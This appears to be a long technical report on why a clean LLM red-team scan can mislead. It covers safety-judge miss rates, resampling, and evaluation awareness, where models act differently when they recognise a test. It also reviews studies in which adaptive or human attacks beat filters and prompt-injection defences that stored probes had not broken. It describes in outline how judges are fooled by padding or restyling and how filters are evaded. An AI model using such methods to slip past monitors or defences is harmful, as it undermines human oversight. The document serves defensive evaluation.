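| StrongReject | 93.0% | 8 (11%) | 15 |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 18 (25%) | 30 |

The JailbreakBench judge gives each reply a single verdict. It is wrong on fewer than 15% of the replies but misses a quarter of the successful jailbreaks. StrongReject first checks whether the reply is a refusal and, if it isn't, rates how specific and convincing it is. JADES divides the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

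On Mu's other dataset, which includes refusals, the same calculation gives miss rates of about 10% for JADES and 12% for StrongReject. JADES's developers may have built that dataset around their own idea of a successful jailbreak. But JADES also did best on JailMeter-Eva, which came from the developers of a competing judge. Both datasets are small and only in English.

### Style, length and unfamiliar replies

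A detector that misses few harmful replies in one set may miss more when the replies change. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, gave four safety judges 100 labelled replies, half of them harmful. They had another model rewrite the replies in different styles without changing their meaning. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. In a separate test, the researchers added long harmless passages to the replies and left the harmful content in place.

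| Judge | Missed, original replies | Missed, rewritten as stories | Missed, harmless text added at the end | Missed, harmless text added at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 28% | 90% |

WildGuard had the lowest miss rate on the original replies, at 2%, but it missed every harmful reply once the replies contained the extra text. The effect differed between judges, and ShieldGemma even caught more harmful replies when the extra text came only at the end. The test included only 50 harmful replies, so WildGuard's 2% is a single miss and is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 9%.

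Style matters for scans because many attacks change the style of the reply. A successful grandma probe in garak, for example, may well produce a story, the style that raised the miss rate of three of the four judges. Bullet points made almost no difference.

Eiras and colleagues treat the added text as a deliberate attack on the judge by someone who controls the model or can steer its replies. Length may cause problems even without an attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that measured success rates fall as replies get longer. They point out that adding words to the end of a harmful reply shouldn't normally make it harmless, and suggest that the detector's errors vary with length. When Eiras and colleagues made the added text much longer, the HarmBench judge's miss rate rose to 94%.

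An apologetic opening can also shift a judge's preferences, by up to 98% in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's *Safer or Luckier?* (2025). That figure isn't a miss rate, but a judge influenced in this way could miss a harmful reply that begins with an apology. Larger models weren't always more robust, and the judges that agreed best with people weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead. Good agreement on a standard set of labelled replies is therefore limited evidence of how a judge will behave in a scan.

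The largest of these human-labelled studies mainly found false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected labels for 6,642 replies from five attacks on four models. A StrongReject scoring model had flagged all 6,642, but people judged only 1,437 harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other automated judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the subject of the request.

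These results don't show how many successful attacks StrongReject missed, because the researchers labelled only replies that it had flagged. They explain that reading the unflagged replies would have used up their budget mostly on refusals. This is a reasonable way to check claims that an attack works, but it leaves out the unflagged replies, which matter most when a scan is clean.

Some judges also fail to follow the rules they are given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when new context or a new definition of safety conflicted with what they had learned in training. This is a concern for scans of specialised applications, such as the earlier example of a bank's support agent that must never give investment advice. Most models would rate such advice harmless, so a judge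 that applied the safety standard it learned in training would pass a reply that broke the bank's rule.

### garak's figures for its own detectors

garak comes with a file of test results for those of its detectors that its developers have checked against labelled replies. The file lists precision, recall and F1 for each detector. For a clean result, recall is the figure to look up. The documentation prints an entry with a recall of 0.90, but only to illustrate the file's format, so it shouldn't be taken as the recall of any particular detector.

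garak ranks detectors by F1 and calls any score above 0.8 "Excellent". That label can hide many missed successes. A detector that never raises a false alarm and catches 68% of successes has an F1 of 0.81, so it counts as excellent even though it misses nearly a third. A detector that catches every success but is wrong about half its hits has an F1 of 0.67 and counts only as "Good". The second would be far better for confirming a clean result, provided that somebody read the hits.

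Some of the labels behind these figures come from people and some from a group of language models. Where models supplied the labels, recall measures agreement with them, so a success that all the models missed doesn't count against the detector. According to garak's documentation, a low score for a string-matching detector such as DAN may reflect its narrow design rather than a fault. That is fair, but the scan report still omits the successes the detector misses.

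Results from an untested detector can look better than those from a tested one, because garak assumes the untested detector is perfect when calculating confidence intervals. Suppose two detectors each flag 10% of replies and raise no false alarms. If the first has a measured recall of 60%, correcting for it raises the estimated success rate to about 17%. The second has no measured recall, so its interval stays around 10%, even if it misses just as many successes.

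### What better detectors cost

Better judges are fairly cheap compared with the scan. In the study by Erez and colleagues, generating the replies for one scan cost about $15. Replacing the few default detectors where a judge would help most cost another $0.15 and raised average accuracy from 72% to 82%. An extra $1.66 raised it to 88.6%. Replacing the detectors in all 22 categories cost $5.25 and gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing only 17, because some default detectors were better than the judge.

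These prices depend on the model and the length of the prompts. One category, Latent Injection, accounted for nearly half of the text the judge read. The gains are measured in accuracy, so the study doesn't show how many more successful attacks a team would catch for the money it spends.

A panel of judges costs more than a single judge and doesn't always help. Erez and colleagues combined Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 by majority vote and got 88% accuracy, compared with 89% for Grok-4.1 alone. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant improved reliability by choosing a panel's members carefully, but the panel was still sensitive to superficial features of the replies.

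Majority voting can also produce a false clean result, because two judges that miss a success can outvote the one that catches it. It is safer to have a person read every reply that any judge flags. This creates more work when the judges raise many false alarms, and it can't recover a success that all of them miss.

Small classifiers make it practical to check every reply. The smaller of the two that Jeon and colleagues trained processed about 245 replies per second, while Llama Guard 4 processed 1.3 on the same machine. The researchers recommend using such classifiers as a first filter and slower judges for the difficult cases. But in a scan, a successful attack that the first filter misses may never reach the slower judge. The classifiers also learned from the majority verdicts of seven judges, so they may have learned some of the judges' mistakes.

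Brokman and colleagues suggest that regulators set a minimum accuracy for each type of attack a scanner claims to detect. A minimum sensitivity would be more useful for interpreting clean results, since a detector can be very accurate on a well-defended model without ever detecting a successful attack. Researchers can support such a standard by reporting missed successes and false alarms separately. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which proposes another method for judging jailbreaks, does this for every classifier it tests on two labelled datasets.

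A team can check its detector without waiting for a standard by reading a random sample of the replies the detector passed. If the team reads 300 and finds no successful attack, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the share of all passed replies that are missed successes. When successes are very rare, it is more efficient to give the detector replies known to be harmful and count how many it flags. If it flags 60 out of 60, its miss rate on replies of that kind is probably below 5%. The test replies should match the length and style of the target's own, and some should break the application's specific rules, because judges that do well on standard examples can fail on these.

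## Repeat runs, changed settings and later versions

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it gives different replies when a scanner sends the same prompts again. A clean result may therefore not repeat, even if the detector is perfect and nobody has changed the target. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

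1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | over 99.9% |

With garak's default of five replies per prompt, a scan would usually miss a prompt that works 1% of the time. Someone who sends that prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Asking the same thing 100 times

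Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, came close to testing this directly. They sent 50 harmful requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one try each, none succeeded according to any of three detectors: keyword matching, a trained classifier and a judge using StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers then collected 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Keyword matching found at least one success for all 50 requests, the classifier for 80% of them and the judge for 50%. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand.

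The detectors disagreed so much partly because false alarms accumulate just as successes do. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such replies. Keyword matching counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, including some incoherent ones. The manual estimate and the judge's 50% are more believable, though both are rough.

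A clean first pass is compatible with a 42% success rate after 100 passes. Suppose 25 of the 50 requests each worked on 2% of tries and the other 25 never worked. A single pass through the list would be clean 60% of the time, but about 43% of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 passes.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 prompts from an earlier study, which had reported a success rate of 31% on one try. They sampled 50 replies to each unmodified prompt at a very high temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, according to a different judge. Many of the prompts are barely harmful, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the 83% is weak evidence about the safety of current models. The experiment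 does show that the success rate for one try and the rate for the best of 50 measure different things.

In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature and other sampling settings. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature made some prompts less likely to work, but it gave others that had practically no chance a slight one, which can add up to a large chance over 49 tries.

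The formula applies to a single prompt, so using it on an average across prompts overstates the effect of repetition. Nguyen and colleagues also tried DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request in layers of science fiction, on another old model, Vicuna 7B. Their judge rated 32% of requests as successful with one reply each and 66% with five. If every request had worked on 32% of tries, about 85% would have succeeded within five. Some requests probably worked often and others hardly ever.

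### What hit@k adds

garak's hit@k score estimates the effect of repeated tries from the replies a scan has already collected. If c of a prompt's n replies are hits, the chance that k replies drawn from them include at least one hit is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In garak's example, where hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%, each of the five prompts must have had exactly one hit among its five replies. If one prompt had worked all five times and the other four never had, hit@1 and hit@5 would both be 20%. The hit@5 score therefore distinguishes a target that occasionally fails on every prompt from one that always fails on a single prompt, whereas the overall success rate is the same for both.

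The 100% describes the replies in that scan and doesn't predict the result of another. If each prompt's true success rate were 20%, only about 67% of the prompts would be expected to work at least once in five new tries. garak can't calculate hit@100 from five replies, so a team that wants to know how the model withstands persistent attackers has to collect more replies per prompt.

### Refusals that change between runs

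In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random choice of words. A judge labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got replies with different labels.

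The next table shows the share of requests whose label changed between seeds when the temperature stayed the same.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Some of these changes are only between a refusal and a hedged answer. Larsen also reduced the three labels to two. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowered the average share across all 20 replies from 25% to 18%, and counting it as refusal lowered the share to 11%.

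Changing the seed sometimes changed the replies even at temperature 0, when a model should always choose the most likely word. Llama 3.1 gave identical text for all five seeds on 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 18%, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors. The judge also gave different labels to identical replies on 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave the same text five times. A second scan can therefore gain or lose a hit even when the replies are the same.

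None of the four models had a clean result, since they refused only 79% to 93% of the time. Prompts in a clean scan probably flip less often, because the least stable requests tended to be those the models answered most often. Copyright requests were especially unstable, while the 15 self-harm requests hardly varied.

Larsen recommends at least three replies per request, because the majority label from three matches the majority label from all 20 replies about 95% of the time. That is reasonable for estimating typical behaviour, but an attacker needs only one success. If a request works on 10% of tries, the chance that every reply is a refusal is 73% with three replies and 59% with five.

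### When the deployed target differs from the scanned one

Teams often scan a target with settings that differ from those used in deployment. A scan at temperature 0 is easier to reproduce, but it leaves out much of the variation users will see at 0.8 or 1.0.

The text around a request can also affect whether a model complies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 HarmBench requests with different framings. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests and 12.2% for prompts that described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2 7B. If a short framing can have effects this large, a product's full system prompt could easily make a scan's result better or worse.

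A clean result may also be due to a provider's filter, and attacks blocked during the scan may work once the team moves the model to a host without one. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared two set-ups of the same open-weight model. One ran on its developer's service with the filter active and reasoning on. The other ran on another company's servers with four-bit weights, no filter and reasoning off. A customer might call both Kimi K3, but a scan of one doesn't cover the other. Because several settings differ, comparing the two can't show which setting caused a difference in results.

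Retrieved documents and tools give attackers routes that a scan of the bare model doesn't test. If a support agent reads customers' emails, an attacker can hide instructions in one, but the scanner may have put all its attacks in the chat. With tools, the harm may not appear in the reply. An agent could send a customer's records to an attacker and then answer "Done", and a detector that reads only the reply would probably pass it.

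Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after training on ordinary maths or coding problems, some reasoning models produced arguments for answering harmful requests and then answered them. The tests used StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts. A team that fine-tunes a model after scanning it needs to scan it again.

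Compression stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which slightly alters its calculations. Larsen's results at temperature 0 suggest that even rounding differences can change a model's wording on most requests. The new wording may be just as safe, so a team has to scan the compressed model to learn whether its refusals have changed.

Providers can also update a hosted model without telling customers, and a second clean scan is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If an update raises an attack's success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, a scan of 300 independent attempts will still be clean 22% of the time. Prompts that the target answers inconsistently are better for detecting updates. If such prompts used to succeed half the time and now succeed 80% of the time, a few dozen replies will usually show the difference.

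### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently during a scan if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one.

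Public sets of harmful requests were fairly easy to recognise as tests. Claude Opus 4.6 classed at least 95% of the StrongREJECT exchanges as tests, whichever of four questions the researchers asked. GPT-5.4 classed between 15% and 100% of them as tests, depending on the question. However, most of the real transcripts were coding sessions and ordinary chats, so a model could do well just by classing hostile requests as tests. A model that became more cautious because a request was hostile would be equally cautious with a real attacker who sent the same prompts.

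A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a clean result only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. In 12.6% to 51.8% of runs on public safety benchmarks, these models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers identified 5,000 neurons per model that behaved differently in those passages and held each one at its average value from the rest of the reasoning. The remarks about testing almost disappeared, and QwQ-32B also refused less often.

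That could mean QwQ-32B had refused because it recognised a test. But refusals also fell in runs with no remarks about testing, and the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Some of the same neurons promote refusal directly. When the researchers preserved that part of the neurons' output, about half of the lost refusals returned. Unspoken recognition of a test may explain some of the remaining drop.

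The framing experiment by Nayan and colleagues is also ambiguous. Telling the models that a grader would assess the reply cut average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better in tests. Telling them the situation was real cut it slightly more, so perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious. If recognising a scan reduced every success rate by the same proportion as the grader framing reduced compliance, correcting for this would raise an upper bound of 1% only to about 1.4%. The correction could be much larger for some models, since one of the framings lowered a single model's compliance by 44 percentage points.

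Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly if it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

These three studies used public benchmarks and did not test a scanner's stock probes as a set. Their results probably apply in part to those probes, because scanners replay some public datasets and their own stored prompts are often public too. A test may be recognisable by its format. Nayan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.51 on a dataset that separated the format of a prompt from its purpose. A fixed template may therefore be easier to recognise than a conversation written for the particular application.

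### Why scores expire

A scanner's score can go out of date even if the target stays the same. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes an overall score from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, and warns that "No garak score is stable over time". With the same target and configuration, a newer version of garak will most likely give a worse score. The developers intend this. Newer versions can include attacks that the target has never faced.

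The grading method may also contribute. For each pair of probe and detector, garak grades both the pass rate and how it compares with the rates of recently tested models, then keeps the lower grade. The comparison uses a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the other models' average. If a target passes every attempt on a probe and other models average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its Z-score is +2. If newer models average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same result scores only +1. garak gives its best relative grade only to roughly the top 15%, which on a normal curve starts just above +1, so the target's grade could fall even though its replies were the same.

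The overall score in garak covers only probes in the top two priority tiers, and according to the documentation, relying on it instead of the full report is a security risk. Scores are comparable only between runs with the same version and configuration. If the checksums garak prints with two scores differ, the scores aren't comparable.

When a new version of the scanner finds hits where an older one found none, either the target has become weaker or the scanner has improved. A team can run the old version on the current target. If that scan is still clean, the new hits probably come from new probes or detectors. The team can also run the new detectors on the replies from the original scan. If the new detectors find real successes, the first result was clean only because the old detectors missed them.

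## What new attacks find after stored probes fail

People who report a clean scan often describe its coverage as a number of probes, prompts or risk categories. Garak's developers tag its more than 190 probes with related risks from several published lists. One is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a community-maintained list of the ten most serious risks for software built on language models. A user can group a garak report by OWASP category and may see a pass in every category tested. Each pass means only that the probes in that category failed, and a category may have very few probes.

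### What the counts measure

The probe count measures how many attacks the developers have written code for, including variants of the same idea. The prompt count measures how often a scan tried those attacks, and the category count measures how many headings have at least one probe. None of these counts measures the share of possible attacks that the scan tried.

Software testers can calculate such a share for code because they know how many lines or branches a program has. Code coverage is the proportion of these that the tests run. If tests reach 800 of a program's 1,000 branches, coverage is 80%, and the tester can look up the other 200. Even full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, because a line can work for one input and fail for another.

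Prompts have no such total. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. Most are nonsense, so a tester would rather count the meaningfully different attacks, but nobody has a complete list of those, and people keep inventing new ones.

Adding probes may therefore add little coverage. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) ran 35 garak probes on six models. The table shows attack success rates for two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and the related DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step.

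| Category | Probes | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN jailbreaks | 17 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Malware generation | 4 | 89.5% | 64.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (code that runs in a user's browser) | 4 | 37.2% | 0.0% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| TAP (repeated revision of the prompt) | 1 | 3.7% | 81.5% |
| Adversarial suffix (meaningless-looking text added to a request) | 1 | 0.0% | 47.4% |

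Almost half the probes are DAN jailbreaks, and the two models perform almost identically on them. They differ most in the two categories with only one probe each. A team that dropped the TAP probe would keep 34 of its 35 probes but lose the one on which R1 did worst.

A good result in one category is also weak evidence about another. DeepSeek-V3 resisted every suffix attack but failed on about half of the prompt injections. Its measured failure rate for malware was even higher, but may be inflated, since Erez and colleagues later found that garak's default malware detector was accurate on only about a fifth of replies.

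DeepSeek-V3's clean suffix result comes from one probe. Derczynski and colleagues expect well-protected models to recognise some or all of garak's stored prompts, and suggest generating new attack strings for such models. They also warn that grouping the same results under a different list of risks changes which categories look weak.

### Rewording the attacks

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested what happens to a clean result when the prompts change. The first test used 17 probes for five of the ten OWASP categories. The other five, which include supply-chain flaws and poisoned training data, involve parts of an application that the targets didn't have. Most of the targets were small programs that stood in for a language model, each with different defences.

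The scanner reported 12 findings for jailbreaks and three for system prompt leaks against the undefended target. Maiorano then added a filter that rejected any request matching one of eight patterns of known attack wording. Both counts fell to zero and stayed there in ten repeat runs.

For the second test, Maiorano used a larger set of 60 attack templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each. The filter blocked 4 of the 20 jailbreak templates and 5 of their 100 paraphrases. It blocked 2 of the 8 templates for leaking the system prompt and none of their 40 paraphrases.

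The biggest change came before any paraphrasing, when a filter that had produced a clean result on six jailbreak probes blocked only a fifth of the jailbreak templates in the larger set. The clean result therefore depended mainly on which prompts were in the first set. The evidence on paraphrasing is weaker. Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original trigger words, which almost guarantees that a filter based on those words will miss the new versions, although a real attacker can avoid them just as easily. The significance tests also treat the paraphrases of one template as independent, which probably makes the effect look more certain than it is.

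An attack that gets past the filter hasn't necessarily succeeded, because a real model might refuse it. When Maiorano put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the filter, the blocking rates stayed exactly the same, and Maiorano concluded that Gemini's safety training had added nothing measurable on these prompts. However, the test counted a reply as blocked only if it contained one stock refusal phrase or an error code. Gemini could have refused many requests using different wording without changing the blocking rates.

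Another target had no jailbreak filter, only limits on usage, such as five requests per second. The scanner reported no jailbreaks there either. It had sent requests too quickly, and the target had answered some with errors. When Maiorano sent the 60 templates slowly enough to stay under the limit, the target blocked none of them.

Users of garak can run a similar check on their own targets with buffs, components that paraphrase, translate or encode a probe's prompts before garak sends them.

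### People and automated attacks in 2024

Paraphrasing an attack keeps its original idea, but a person can try a different one. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early comparison of human and automated attacks, found that this made a large difference. Experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers tried the same one. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences.

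| Defence | All automated attacks combined | People | Average time for a successful attack by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The automated result for CYGNET comes from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different system prompt, so its row is a less reliable comparison than the others.

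Three of the six automated attacks failed against LAT on all 240 requests. If the requests were independent, each of those results would put the attack's success rate below about 1.2%. That bound may well be right for each attack, but people using other methods succeeded on three-quarters of the same requests.

The automated results also made CYGNET look safer than RR, but people broke CYGNET more often. A team that relied on the clean result to choose between them would probably have picked the defence weaker against people.

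The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human skill. Each automated attack had to work in a single message, whereas people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. But some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which the people lacked. For these reasons, Li, Han and colleagues caution against reading the results as a direct contest.

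They also left out Crescendo, one of the multi-turn attacks now in Giskard, because its developers had not yet released the code. A current scan with multi-turn attacks switched on would probably find more than the six attacks did in 2024. A scan limited to single messages would still have much the same gap.

### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the broadest retest so far, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

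In some experiments a language model adapted the attacks to the target's replies automatically, and in others people did it by hand.

The clearest before-and-after figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an attacker tries to take control of an AI agent through text from an outside source. The fixed test used one stored attack template throughout. The adaptive search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. The table's median query count includes only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

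| Target | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini with MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

PIGuard is a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions, which would suggest that the outside text is causing them.

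The fixed attacks had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, both with no extra defence and with each of seven added defences, so they couldn't show whether any of the defences helped. They also all used the same template, so the 0% results come close to being a single test of one idea. Under the adaptive search, success rates ranged from 47% to 81%.

A target can also score well because it does less. Adding PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and an agent that fails most tasks has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's instructions.

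The researchers gave their attackers information that an outsider may not have. The search could use the confidence scores of some detectors, and the models trained to attack received a description of the defence. It is reasonable to assume that a determined attacker will eventually learn how a defence works, especially a published one, but the success rates apply to well-informed attackers with a large budget.

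One group of defences was left out because its design would have made the attack fail in most of the scenarios. In these systems, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add new ones. The approach suits only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next. Where it does apply, the design is stronger evidence of safety than a list of failed attacks.

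### Public competitions and a current product

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges, although most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with a defence that repeats the user's request after the outside text, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. If each probe in a scan had an independent 0.2% chance of working, a scan of 300 probes would come back clean about 55% of the time, even on a target that participants broke.

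The rate per submission is low partly because many participants were beginners or kept resending similar text, so it is a poor measure of what the best participants could do.

A product test in 2026 had a similar outcome. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test a setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. The firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and reported that 0.00% of the attacks succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded about 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

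Both results can be correct. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same outcome, the firm's test puts an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate for scenarios of that kind. Rehberger's attack was of a different kind because it contained no instruction to do anything harmful, whereas prompt injection usually depends on hidden instructions. The small sample makes the 60% to 80% figure imprecise, but a few successes are enough to show that the attack works.

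### Where automation finds more

These studies support testing with new attacks, but they don't show that people are always better at it than software. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on the 29 scenarios both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The researchers expect that running the search several times would improve its results considerably.

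The strongest evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a public site where people attack protected language models to obtain a hidden code. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved automation.

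Persistence seems to explain much of the advantage of automated attacks. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. In one session, a script succeeded on its 614th attempt. On the hardest challenge, only 0.03% of submissions worked, and 14 of 311 users solved it.

People who write scripts may also be more skilled or more determined than people who attack manually. Mulla and colleagues used the number of requests as one sign that a session was automated, so persistent attackers were more likely to be counted as automated. Another bias works in the other direction, because people have little reason to write a script for an easy challenge. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but many of the quick successes probably came on challenges that nobody needed to automate.

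The study is good evidence for using automated attacks but weaker evidence for using stored probes, because users wrote their scripts for a particular challenge and many changed their approach in response to the target's replies. PyRIT's adaptive scenario stops after three techniques per objective. A scanner's owner could bring it closer to what these users did by raising that limit and allowing hundreds of attempts on each important objective.

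The success rates for people can't be compared across the studies, because Mulla and colleagues measured how often one user solved one challenge, while Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone in a crowd could break a scenario. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard measure of success, and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. The Crucible results partly fit that argument. Users who combined scripts with manual work solved 63.1% of their challenges, more than those who worked only by hand, but users who relied entirely on scripts solved 76.9%.

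### What a stored set can certify

A stored set works well when the question is about the stored prompts. Suppose a team has fixed 80 jailbreaks and wants to know whether any of them works again after an update. Those 80 are the only prompts in question, so testing them all gives 100% coverage. If one works again, the team knows which fix has failed. Software developers call this regression testing. The team needs to send each prompt several times, but the test still takes few enough resources to repeat with every release.

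People can add new attacks to the stored probes as they find them. Li, Han and colleagues published 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations. Conversations are awkward to replay because the attacker's next message may make no sense if the target replies differently. *M2S* (2025) gives simple rules for turning these conversations into single prompts, and reports that the shorter versions largely keep the high success rate. A scanner can then run a test in seconds for an attack that took a person 15 minutes to find.

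A clean regression test shows that this version of the target resisted these prompts under these settings. The result becomes misleading when people treat the prompts as a sample of everything an attacker might try, particularly if the developers have trained the target on similar ones. Derczynski and colleagues point out that defenders can aim to score well against known weaknesses without caring whether the same protection works against other weaknesses.

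MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injections that follow known templates. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, this training cut the success rate of the stored template from 35% to 5%, but cut that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%.

The training did make the attacker's work harder. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, which is between two and three times as many but still very few. This count describes the change more usefully than the fixed test, which made it look like a sevenfold improvement, or the adaptive success rate, which made it look like almost no improvement.

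### Measuring the attacker's cost

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a ranking based on this kind of measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, used software to recombine them in many ways, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models.

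| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the domains tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above about $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above about $14,000 if one exists |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted an automated search that found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the other two models. This is important evidence that some models don't fall quickly to a serious automated attack. The results don't show that developers have solved prompt injection in agents, which is a different problem and the one Rehberger's attack exploited.

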